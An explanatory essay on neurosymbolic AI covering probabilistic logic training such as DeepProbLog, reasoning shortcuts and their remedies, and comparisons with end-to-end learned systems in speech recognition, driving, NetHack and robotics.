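Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules in which facts can have probabilities. Their extension lets a neural network supply some of those probabilities. The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training example consisted of two images and their sum, and the program had one rule:

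addition(Image1, Image2, Z) ← digit(Image1, X), digit(Image2, Y), Z = X + Y

The probability of a sum follows from this rule in three steps:

1. The network processes each image separately and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9.
2. If the two readings are independent, the probability of reading the first image as a and the second as b is the product of the two probabilities.
3. Each pair of digits has exactly one sum, and the images can show only one pair, so the probability of a sum is the total for all the pairs that produce it.

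In symbols, for images x₁ and x₂ and a sum s:

P(s | x₁, x₂) = Σ_{a+b=s} p(a | x₁) · p(b | x₂)

A sum of 8 has nine such pairs, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. The calculation is the same as for the car with the dashboard camera, except that addition replaces the stopping rule.

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, so the label is 8. The half-trained network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 for 3 and 0.3 for 8, and the second 0.4 for 5 and 0.6 for 6.

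| Reading | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 8 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 9 |
| 8 and 5 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 13 |
| 8 and 6 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 14 |

The system's best answer is 9, which is wrong. Training tries to increase the logarithm of the correct sum's probability, now 0.28. Only one reading in the table gives 8, so anyone who knows the sum can infer that the digits are 3 and 5. The correction for each digit is its probability once the sum is known, minus its probability before:

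| Image | Digit | Before | Given a sum of 8 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 |
| First | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Second | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Second | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

These corrections apply to the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and backpropagation uses them to update the weights. The second image gets the larger correction because the network was further from the right answer there, even though the image had no label identifying it as a 5.

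The network learns nothing from some examples. If it assigns 50% probability to 3 and 50% to 5 for each image, a sum of 8 fits "3 and 5" as well as "5 and 3", so every correction is zero. It needs other examples, such as two 3s labelled 6, to tell the digits apart.

The method depends on probabilities. A small change in a weight usually leaves a true-or-false conclusion unchanged, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight during training. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, an extended version of the work, that probabilities suit this kind of training better than discrete logical values.

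Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that took two images of digits and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate because it only had to learn to recognize digits, not to add them. With a small change to the program, it could use the digit reader trained on single-digit sums to add three-digit numbers. Accuracy fell somewhat as errors in individual digits accumulated, but the ordinary network could not do the longer task at all.

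### Words and colours from answers

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of training to CLEVR. A pretrained object detector found the objects, and a network turned each one into a vector. The system also learned a vector for each word, such as "red", and gave an object a higher score for "red" the more similar the two vectors were. The steps of the question's program used these scores instead of yes-or-no values, so training could adjust the vectors when an answer was wrong.

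Training began with simple questions about single objects and moved on to harder ones. Without labels for colours or shapes, and without example programs, the system reached 98.9 percent accuracy, slightly below NS-VQA. People still supplied the list of operations, such as filtering and counting.

CLEVR's questions may have made this easier than elsewhere. They combine "red" with other words in thousands of ways, so a system that confused red with cubes would soon get answers wrong. A rule for when to stop a car distinguishes far fewer things, so it may expose fewer such confusions.

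### Why exact calculation becomes expensive

Two images of single digits have 100 possible readings, but two three-digit numbers have a million, and two fifteen-digit numbers have 10³⁰. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. The circuit helps only if the problem has a suitable structure. In general, the calculation is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, and no known method is fast in every case.

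Addition has a suitable structure. *DeepProofLog* (2025) describes a calculation that goes column by column, as people do on paper, and tracks the probability of a carry. Each column has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so adding two fifteen-digit numbers takes about 3,000 steps.

Two other well-known methods change how the rules enter the calculation. The Semantic Loss penalises a network during training for assigning probability to symbols that conflict with the rules and the correct answer. The finished network runs without the rules, so it is fast, but nothing prevents it from breaking them. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. This avoids adding up every combination, but two logically equivalent rules can then train the network differently.

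Abductive learning avoids the sum altogether by working backwards from the answer to a single guess about the symbols. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) introduced the method and demonstrated it on labelled equations. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) sets out the loop, which for the images of 3 and 5 would run as follows:

1. The network's best reading is 3 and 6.
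2. The reasoner finds that 3 + 6 is not 8, so the reading must be wrong.
3. It lists the nine pairs that do add up to 8.
4. It selects the pair that best fits the network's scores, here 3 and 5.
5. The network trains on 3 and 5 as if a person had supplied those labels.

The reasoner can be any program that finds consistent explanations, because training does not have to pass through it. The fourth step is risky because if the reasoner selects the wrong pair, the network learns from a wrong label, which makes the same mistake more likely next time.

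### Learning the rules as well

In all these systems, people supplied the rules or at least the operations. In *Making Sense of Raw Input*, Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) tried to learn rules and symbols together. Their Apperception Engine receives a sequence of observations and searches for a short set of rules and starting facts that would reproduce it. The rules and facts must also describe a coherent world in which, for example, an object cannot have two incompatible properties at once.

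For images, they used a network with binary weights, so they could express it in logic and have one solver search for the weights and the rules at the same time. From a short sequence of small pictures of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing blocks, the engine found explicit rules for what happens when the player moves. It needed very little data, but each extra weight makes the search larger, so the approach is hard to extend to photographs.

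SATNet, introduced in 2019, seemed to offer a way to do this with ordinary training. It is a network layer that learns logical constraints from examples and then searches for true-or-false values that satisfy as many of them as possible. After training on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles with their solutions, it solved 98.3 percent of 1,000 new ones without being given the rules.

The SATNet paper also reported 63.2 percent accuracy on "visual Sudoku", in which the puzzle consists of images of digits. It put the best possible result at 74.8 percent. The image network could read 99.2 percent of digits correctly and an average puzzle has 36.2 given digits, so the chance of reading them all correctly is 0.992^36.2, or about 0.748.

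In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found that this result depended on leaked labels. Training compared SATNet's whole output with the solved grid, including the squares that were already filled in. This is harmless when the puzzle consists of symbols, because SATNet only copies those squares, but when the puzzle consists of images, the correct digit for each filled-in square labels its image.

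Without the leak, SATNet solved no visual puzzles in ten runs. Even with the leak, eight of ten runs failed completely. In the other two, SATNet began to solve puzzles only after the image network had learned to read digits from the leaked labels. This was in effect the older method of training the front end on labels before adding the reasoner.

*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) then added an initial label-free training stage, and SATNet reached full accuracy on the version of visual Sudoku without the leak. So SATNet can learn visual Sudoku without digit labels, but training everything together from the final answers was not enough.

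### Right answers from wrong symbols

SATNet's failure was visible in its score, but a system can also fit its training answers as well as possible with symbols that have the wrong meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies these cases, which are called reasoning shortcuts.

The simplest example uses XOR, a rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network learns to read images of 0 and 1 from XOR answers alone, and it learns them the wrong way round:

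| Images | Correct reading | Swapped reading | XOR of either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right and every symbol is wrong. The table already contains all possible inputs, so more data cannot help.

Addition is safer than XOR. Suppose one network reads both images and always reads the digit d as some digit f(d). Two images of d have the sum 2d, so a network that gets this sum right must satisfy f(d) + f(d) = 2d, which means f(d) = d. XOR provides no such check, because two equal bits give 0 whether both are 0 or both are 1.

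This protection disappears if the training examples leave out too many pairs. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every alternative. The first of these fixes the meaning of 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

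The protection also depends on the network processing each image separately. In the 2023 tests, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on all possible inputs for addition and for a three-bit version of XOR. They kept 30 successful runs of each method and counted how many had learned a shortcut.

| Method | Three-bit XOR | Addition | Either task, reading each input separately |
|---|---|---|---|
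| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

For example, a network that processes both digits together can report them in the wrong order without changing the sum. The zeros for XOR are consistent with the two-bit example because swapping 0 and 1 in three bits changes the answer, since 0, 0, 0 gives 0 and 1, 1, 1 gives 1.

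### Pedestrians and red lights

Since PEDESTRIAN and RED_LIGHT both lead to STOP, confusing them becomes dangerous only when the rules change. For example, if engineers turn the car into an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it will not stop during an emergency for a pedestrian that the front end labels RED_LIGHT.

An "or" rule also provides only a weak training signal for its parts. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a game that the player wins if either of two coins shows heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. The network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and the ball has a 0.5 probability of being red. The chance of winning is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. A small increase in the first coin's probability of heads raises the chance of winning eight times as much as the same increase for the second, because the first coin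 already accounts for most wins. Similarly, once RED_LIGHT is high whenever the car should stop, training does little to develop PEDESTRIAN.

The problem extends beyond toy examples to BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 true-or-false symbols. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the correct actions alone, it reached an F1 score of 71.4 out of 100 for the actions but only 39.4 for the symbols. Adding labels for the symbols raised the symbol score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Since the symbols were far from perfect even with labels, some of the errors must come from difficult images or poor labels. Marconato and colleagues did find poor labels for turning left.

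*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut that can occur when rules provide most of the training signal. A network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false. For example, it can satisfy "if PEDESTRIAN, then STOP" by never reporting a pedestrian.

Shortcuts do no harm if users need only the final answers and the rules and conditions stay the same. But they undermine the ability to change the rules later and to explain decisions, which are two of the main reasons for having readable symbols. A car with swapped symbols would report stopping for a red light when there was none. Formal checks also fail, because proving that the car always stops when PEDESTRIAN is true does not protect pedestrians if the symbol means something else. Even Belle and Marcus accept that networks may learn unintended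 properties and call this a concern today.

A system that also learns its rules has even more ways to go wrong, because mistaken symbols and mistaken rules can together produce the right answer. Labelling the symbols then helps less, since a network with correct symbols may still learn the wrong rules.

### Remedies and their costs

Marconato and colleagues review the known remedies in their overview, and the most reliable ones tend to need extra labels.

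| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols | Corrects wrong meanings directly | Expensive, and in the worst case every combination of symbols needs labels |
| Add rules | If a light cannot be red and green at once, a pedestrian at a green light cannot count as RED_LIGHT | Needs expertise and suitable examples, and nobody can change the rules of addition |
| Add tasks | Symbols must give right answers to several questions | Every task needs its own answers |
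| Process objects separately | Prevents mix-ups between objects | Something must first find the objects |
| Reconstruct the image from the symbols | Discourages using one symbol for different things | Does not prevent swaps, and is hard for street scenes |
| Encourage varied symbols | Discourages relying on only a few symbols | Cheap, but without a guarantee |
| Provide a few typical examples | Anchors each symbol to known cases | Works only if examples of a symbol resemble one another to the network |

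An additional task has to distinguish between readings of the digits that give the same answer on the first task. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a shortcut remains even if the network also has to say which digit is larger. Asking for the product works better because the sum and product together determine the two digits, though not their order. In the 2023 tests, DeepProbLog's F1 score for digits was 0 when it learned from sums alone, 37.6 from products alone, and 99.8 from both.

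Remedies that fail on their own can also work in combination. In a harder test, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. An even pair can have the same sum as an odd pair, as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 do, which makes shortcuts possible. The table shows the F1 scores for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
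|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Some symbol labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Some labels and varied symbols | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the scores for the sums ranged from 85 to 99, so a developer who checked only the sums could have missed the problem. The best combination of remedies depended on the method, and Marconato and colleagues concluded that there was no general solution.

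Work since 2025 has mostly tried to reduce the number of labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports significant improvements from anchoring each symbol to very few labelled examples, including on BDD-OIA. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled example per symbol. For instance, nine pairs of digits sum to 10, and one labelled image of each digit can help the network identify the correct pair.

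Harder rules may need far more labelled images than simple ones. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026), labels for 1 percent of the images were enough for simple rules, but a rule that depended on accurate colours and positions failed at 1 and 25 percent and became solvable only at 75 percent.

Developers can also check a set of rules for possible shortcuts before training. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether a set of rules allows any, and how much computation it takes to find out. Neither check shows which shortcut a network will learn. To investigate this, *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) trains models from scratch and compares their shortcuts with the symmetries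 of the rules.

Driving remains the hardest case. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, researchers have tried four of the remedies, including symbol labels and typical examples, on the driving dataset BDD-OIA, and none removed all the shortcuts.

### Detecting symbols that the answers cannot settle

If a shortcut remains, the system can at least indicate its uncertainty. The bears method trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to find different solutions. If one learns that a pedestrian is a red light and another learns the opposite, their averaged prediction is uncertain for both symbols. Their predictions for green lights still match, because the task's answers determine what GREEN_LIGHT must mean. People can then label only the uncertain symbols. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them multiplies the compute required.

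A single network that scores each symbol independently usually cannot express this kind of doubt. For images of 1 and 0 with XOR as the rule, the network should give "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" a probability of 0.5 each. But if each bit independently has a 0.5 probability of being 1, then "0 and 0" and "1 and 1" get 0.25 each, and both give the wrong answer. The interface has to carry probabilities for whole combinations, which again requires more computation.

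Another option is to return to separate training, with a front end that has already learned its symbols elsewhere. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tests this with vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text. Models trained end to end on three simple reasoning tasks did well on familiar kinds of input but failed when conditions changed. A version called VLC, which used the model only to recognise objects and applied the rules exactly, was consistently more accurate under changed conditions. Its symbols do not get their meaning from the task's answers, so an "or" in the rules does not lead the model to swap them. They can still be wrong, because such models sometimes fail to recognise even basic visual concepts.

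## How has the division fared against fully learned systems?

In an interview in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), dismissed the idea of putting a network in front of rules. He complained that supporters of symbolic AI wanted to use deep learning as "a kind of low-level servant" to supply their reasoning programs with symbols. He compared this to admitting that electric motors are excellent and then using one to inject petrol into a petrol engine.

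The analogy to an electric motor, which can turn the wheels by itself, assumes that a network good enough to perceive could also do the reasoning. Whether it can depends on the task. Fully learned systems have won in speech recognition. In driving, the two approaches have become more alike, and in robotics, explicit planning still helps with long sequences of moves.

Gary Marcus made the opposite case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He argued for hybrids because much human knowledge is already in symbols and deep learning still struggled with arithmetic. He also argued that symbols were better for complex reasoning, database queries and formal proofs that a system is safe, and that nobody could see why a network had made a particular decision.

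The point about arithmetic was true of the models of 2022 but is much weaker now. Hinton's forecasts have had problems too. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but Marcus noted in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced any radiologists. Direct comparisons between systems are better evidence than Marcus's or Hinton's predictions.

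### Speech recognition

By about 2010, statistics had replaced most of the hand-written knowledge that systems like Harpy relied on. A typical speech recogniser had three main parts. An acoustic model scored short slices of the recording against a list of speech sounds, a dictionary listed the pronunciation of each word, and a language model estimated which sequences of words were likely. A search then found the sentence with the best combined score.

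In speech recognition, neural networks first replaced only the acoustic model, leaving the dictionary, language model and search in place. In a 2012 review, Hinton and colleagues from four laboratories reported a test on recorded telephone conversations. With the same 309 hours of training data, a network reduced the share of wrong words from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. This was one of deep learning's first big practical successes, and the network had the subordinate role that Hinton later mocked.

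The second step was to train one network to turn sound directly into letters. *Listen, Attend and Spell*, a 2015 paper by Chan and colleagues, described such a network, which needed no pronunciation dictionary. The network got 14.1 percent of words wrong on a test of Google voice searches, while the best conventional recogniser got 8 percent wrong. Two years later Chiu and colleagues at Google trained an improved version on 12,500 hours of speech. Its error rate was 5.6 percent, against 6.7 percent for the best conventional system. In 2019 Google began putting a fully learned recogniser on its phones.

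The comparison in speech recognition was fairly even, because the same company had strong versions of both designs and tested them on the same task. The learned system probably won because companies had huge numbers of transcribed recordings to train the network on. A misheard word also usually did little harm. The result is weaker evidence about rules, because the parts the network replaced were mostly statistical already. Only the dictionary still resembled the hand-written knowledge of an expert system.

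### Driving

In the DARPA Urban Challenge of November 2007, driverless cars drove among other traffic on the streets of a closed air base in California. They had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic law. Carnegie Mellon's winning car, Boss, used lasers and radar to locate obstacles, and hand-written programs to decide when to change lanes or whose turn it was at a junction. DARPA gave the teams a digital map that included the stop signs, so the cars did not have to recognise them.

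During the 2010s, developers of automated driving systems switched to trained networks for recognising vehicles, pedestrians and signs, but kept much of the planning in ordinary code. These systems used a learned perceptual front end on a large commercial scale.

Tesla then abandoned much of the division. Version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers widely in early 2024, used a single network for city streets. According to Tesla's release notes, this network, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla could collect the clips from its customers' cars, much as Google could collect voice searches.

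One of Marcus's examples from before this change is a bigger problem for hybrids than he suggests. In the Nautilus essay he describes a Tesla that approached a person holding up a stop sign in the road. The car recognised neither the person nor the sign, and the driver had to take over. Marcus blames deep learning, but Tesla's software still contained much hand-written planning code at the time, and a rule about stop signs could not help when the front end had not detected the sign.

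Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has kept more explicit structure because it wants guarantees. In 2017 its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published a set of safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum distance d that a car must keep behind another:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

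Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at the rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, a is 3 metres per second squared, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8. The minimum distance is then

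10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

If the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this distance and brakes as required will not hit the car in front. No such proof exists for a network that has only imitated human drivers. Mobileye also argued in 2024 that imitation teaches a network common driving habits even when they are wrong, such as rolling slowly past a stop sign. But the safety proof depends on accurate perception. If the front end measures a gap of 50 metres when it is really 35, the car can satisfy the rule and still be too close.

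Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has adopted parts of both designs. In December 2025 it described a driving model whose parts exchange learned vectors and can be trained together end to end. The model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which lets a separate program check a planned path before the car follows it. Waymo keeps this readable list mainly for checking and simulation, and does not rely on hand-written rules for all its driving decisions.

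Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, studied 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

This does not show that Waymo's structure is safer than Tesla's single network. Waymo's cars have lasers, radar and detailed maps, and operate only in chosen areas. Tesla relies on cameras and sells its system for use almost anywhere. Tesla's crash figures from that period also come mainly from cars with a person supervising, so they measure the software and the driver together.

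### The NetHack Challenge

Hand-written rules did much better in NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which a player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and tries to escape with an amulet. Each game has a new dungeon, and death is permanent. In 2021, 483 entrants registered for a competition to write or train a program that could win NetHack (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No program won a game, so the organisers ranked entries by median score.

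The top three programs were all symbolic. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Marcus presented this as a 3-to-1 defeat of deep learning.

AutoAscend read the screen and updated its record of the map, the monsters and its possessions. It then chose among hand-written "strategies", each with its own conditions for use. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), which examines the program's code, describes a central controller that switches between them. If a monster appeared during exploration, the combat strategy took over, and emergency healing could interrupt combat.

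Each strategy contained detailed knowledge of the game. In combat, the program scored 34 possible actions and chose the best. For food, it followed three rules:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none, eat stored food when hungry.
3. When fainting from hunger, pray, but no more than once every 500 turns.

The best "neural" entry, by the team RAPH, was a hybrid. Hand-written rules decided when to explore, eat or fight, and the network controlled only the fighting, using hand-designed descriptions of the map and monsters. This resembles AlphaGo's arrangement more than a perceptual front end, because a symbolic program called the network when needed. The main contest was therefore between rules alone and rules combined with a network trained to fight. A more fully learned entry, by the company Kakao Brain, finished behind RAPH in the neural ranking.

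NetHack also requires little perception from a program. The game displays the dungeon as text characters, and the competition software identified each object. The result supports hand-written strategy but does not test whether a network can supply rules with reliable symbols.

Programmers in the competition could put years of players' advice into their rules, but nobody had a good way to give that advice to a network learning by trial and error. Hambro and colleagues add that such networks struggled to connect an early decision with a reward that came much later. Even with these advantages, AutoAscend was a weak player. Its median score was only just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score, while human games that end in victory average about 7 million points.

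### NetHack since language models

Language models did not share one of the network's disadvantages, because they had already been trained on text about the game. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures their progress with a different score, taken from BALROG, a set of game-based tests. The score uses the deepest level and the highest experience level a program reaches to estimate how often a human player who got that far would go on to win.

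The best published episode on BALROG's leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6 percent. Fox and colleagues let a model from the GPT-5.6 series write and run code, and gave it a complete, searchable record of the game. Its best first attempt reached 25.7 percent. When models could replay the same dungeon and keep the record, the best of five attempts averaged 24.5 percent, versus 13.5 percent without it. One series of attempts reached 40.8 percent. These are mostly best results, so they overstate how well the models usually play.

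A second test comes closer to the 2021 measure. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten new games each round and let them revise their own notes and programs between rounds. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 in the first few rounds to about 6,000 in the last few. None of the other five models showed a reliable improvement.

Opus 5.5's mean score of 6,000 and AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 do not show which player is better. A few very good games can raise a mean a lot without changing the median, and the two sets of games may also have had different settings.

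The model improved by doing some of the work that programmers had done for AutoAscend. In one early game, its character died while the model was trying to pray by sending individual keystrokes. The model then wrote a rule to pray only through a control program it had built, and in a later game prayer healed the character. The network's weights did not change, so the improvement was in explicit instructions and code that a person could read.

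### The Tufts robot study

In robotics, the fully learned alternative is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces a robot's movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLA called π0 with a neurosymbolic system at Tufts University, with each controlling a simulated arm.

The main task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one piece at a time, without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. Duggan and colleagues used blocks on marked areas to make the pieces easier to handle. Three blocks require seven moves, and four require fifteen.

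The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. A solver turned these into a set of actions, each with conditions and effects, and an ordinary planning program used the actions to find a solution. Small networks then carried out each step, guided by another network that located the blocks in the camera images.

Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. One version received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received a correct plan, one command at a time.

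| Measure | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Marcus welcomed the study in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* as evidence that symbolic planning helps a system generalise. In the middle column, however, π0 failed every three-block game even with a perfect plan, so poor planning cannot explain those failures. Duggan and colleagues say π0 failed mainly because it could not place the arm accurately enough.

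A simple calculation supports this. If each move succeeds 87 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of completing seven moves is

0.87⁷ ≈ 0.38

This is close to the 34 percent that π0 achieved alone. The same calculation gives 93 percent for the neurosymbolic system, which achieved 95. Differences in single moves seem to account for much of the gap, although the errors were not really independent, because most of π0's failures came early in the game.

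π0 showed a different weakness in the four-block game. If each of the fifteen moves had an 87 percent chance of success, π0 would complete the game in about 12 percent of attempts, but it never did. It appeared to repeat the three-block solution, even in the version that received the right commands. The planner could handle a fourth block because the same actions applied to it.

### What knowledge did the robot receive?

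Duggan and colleagues say that nobody wrote the puzzle's rules or the planner's actions by hand, but people still supplied important information. They labelled the changes between states in the demonstrations, and the training data showed which stacking moves could follow one another. A filter limited each movement network to the relevant blocks. A user specified the starting and goal states at test time.

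π0 did not get this help, though it did get six times as many demonstrations. Its training script also applied a conversion intended for a different kind of movement data, but Duggan and colleagues found the same general pattern without it. The comparison shows what a specialised design can achieve with a small amount of data. It is only a partial test of a perceptual front end, because the camera mainly guided the arm once the user had described the puzzle to the planner.

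The energy comparison needs a similar qualification. The specialised system used about 80 times less energy in training, but it can only do tasks of this kind, while developers can adapt π0 to many others. Marcus himself calls the Tufts system "purpose-built". Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* reports that the system uses 5 percent of the VLA's energy when running, but the paper's measurements show about 10 percent for the three-block game.

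### Search without hand-named symbols

A later experiment on a real robot separates the value of search from the value of human-readable symbols. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, used a four-disk Tower of Hanoi with actual rods. Their system planned explicitly, but nobody gave its symbols names. It worked in four steps:

1. A network turned each camera image into a vector, and another learned to move the arm from one recorded situation towards another.
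2. A program estimated how many control steps the arm would need to get from one situation to another. It then chose a small set of situations such that the arm could reach at least one of them from anywhere in the data within a fixed number of steps.
3. A network learned which of the chosen situations could follow which.
4. An ordinary search found the shortest route to the goal, and the arm followed it, using the camera to correct small errors.

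Xu and colleagues compared this system with two learned models that do not search, Cosmos Policy and π0.5. They measured how much of the puzzle each one completed.

| Training and task | Cosmos Policy | π0.5 | Learned states with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions; full puzzle | 76% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Short sequences only; full puzzle | 5% | 3% | 100% |

Both models without search completed single moves perfectly after training on expert demonstrations, so their weakness on the full puzzle was in stringing moves together. This weakness was greatest when they were trained only on sequences of up to five moves. The system with search could combine these short sequences into a solution that was not in its training data.

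This is good evidence for explicit search, but not for a list of symbols written by people, because the program chose its own discrete states according to what the arm could reliably do. In simulation, its best success rate was about 90 percent, compared with 40 percent when it grouped situations by how similar their vectors were. The drawback is that people cannot easily write rules about these states, which is also true of the symbols in Garnelo and colleagues' game-playing program.

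The experiment used only six pairs of starting and goal positions, with three attempts at each. The puzzle also strongly favours search because its world is closed, with four disks, three rods and a known set of legal moves. A household robot cannot rely on having a complete list of possible actions.

Learned models can sometimes complete long tasks without a planner. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) gave a VLA further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives rewards for success. The VLA's success rate rose from 17.3 to 97.6 percent on the long tasks in LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Practice can therefore make a learned model reliable over many steps, at least on tasks where it can practise. Xu and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the solution was longer than any sequence in the training data.

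When a description of the available actions exists, a learned front end can work very well. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model collected the facts needed for a household task and a symbolic planner chose the actions. The system succeeded in 90.3 to 99.5 percent of tasks across two simulators, and a small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model without it. But the planner was given the effects of each action, which the larger model had to work out.

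On real robots, the energy savings have been smaller than in the Tufts simulation. *SkipVLA* (2026) used classical planning to reduce how often a robot had to call its VLA during three pick-and-place tasks. This cut the energy per successful attempt by an average of 29 percent with π0.5 and 52 percent with MolmoAct2. The VLA remained part of the system, so the robot kept its learned skills.

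## What changes when a language model does the translating?

A language model can turn an ordinary request into logic, a planning problem or program code, and a solver can then compute the answer. This gives the old plan a front end that can handle text on many subjects without new training. The main risk is now mistranslation, because a solver that receives the wrong problem will solve it correctly and give no warning. The best models of 2026 mistranslate far less than their predecessors, but they can also solve many of the problems without a solver.

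### Five books on a shelf

Two systems set the pattern. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) combined OpenAI's GPT models with solvers for logic puzzles, and *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combined GPT-4 with a planning program for robot tasks.

One of the puzzles in Logic-LM is about five books on a shelf. Suppose the question is which book is on the far right. The model numbers the positions from 1 on the left to 5 on the right and translates each sentence:

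| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| There are five books: yellow, blue, white, purple and green. | Each has a different number from 1 to 5 |
| The blue book is to the right of the yellow book. | blue > yellow |
| The white book is to the left of the yellow book. | white < yellow |
| The blue book is second from the right. | blue = 4 |
| The purple book is second from the left. | purple = 2 |

The solver tries out positions and goes back whenever a clue rules one out. With blue and purple fixed, only positions 1, 3 and 5 are left. Yellow must be to the left of blue and to the right of white, so yellow is in position 3, white in 1 and green in 5. A final step turns "green = 5" back into English.

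In the car example, engineers chose PEDESTRIAN and RED_LIGHT in advance. Here the model invents new symbols for each puzzle, so it can handle things no engineer thought of. But nobody has checked what the new symbols mean, or whether the clues use them correctly.

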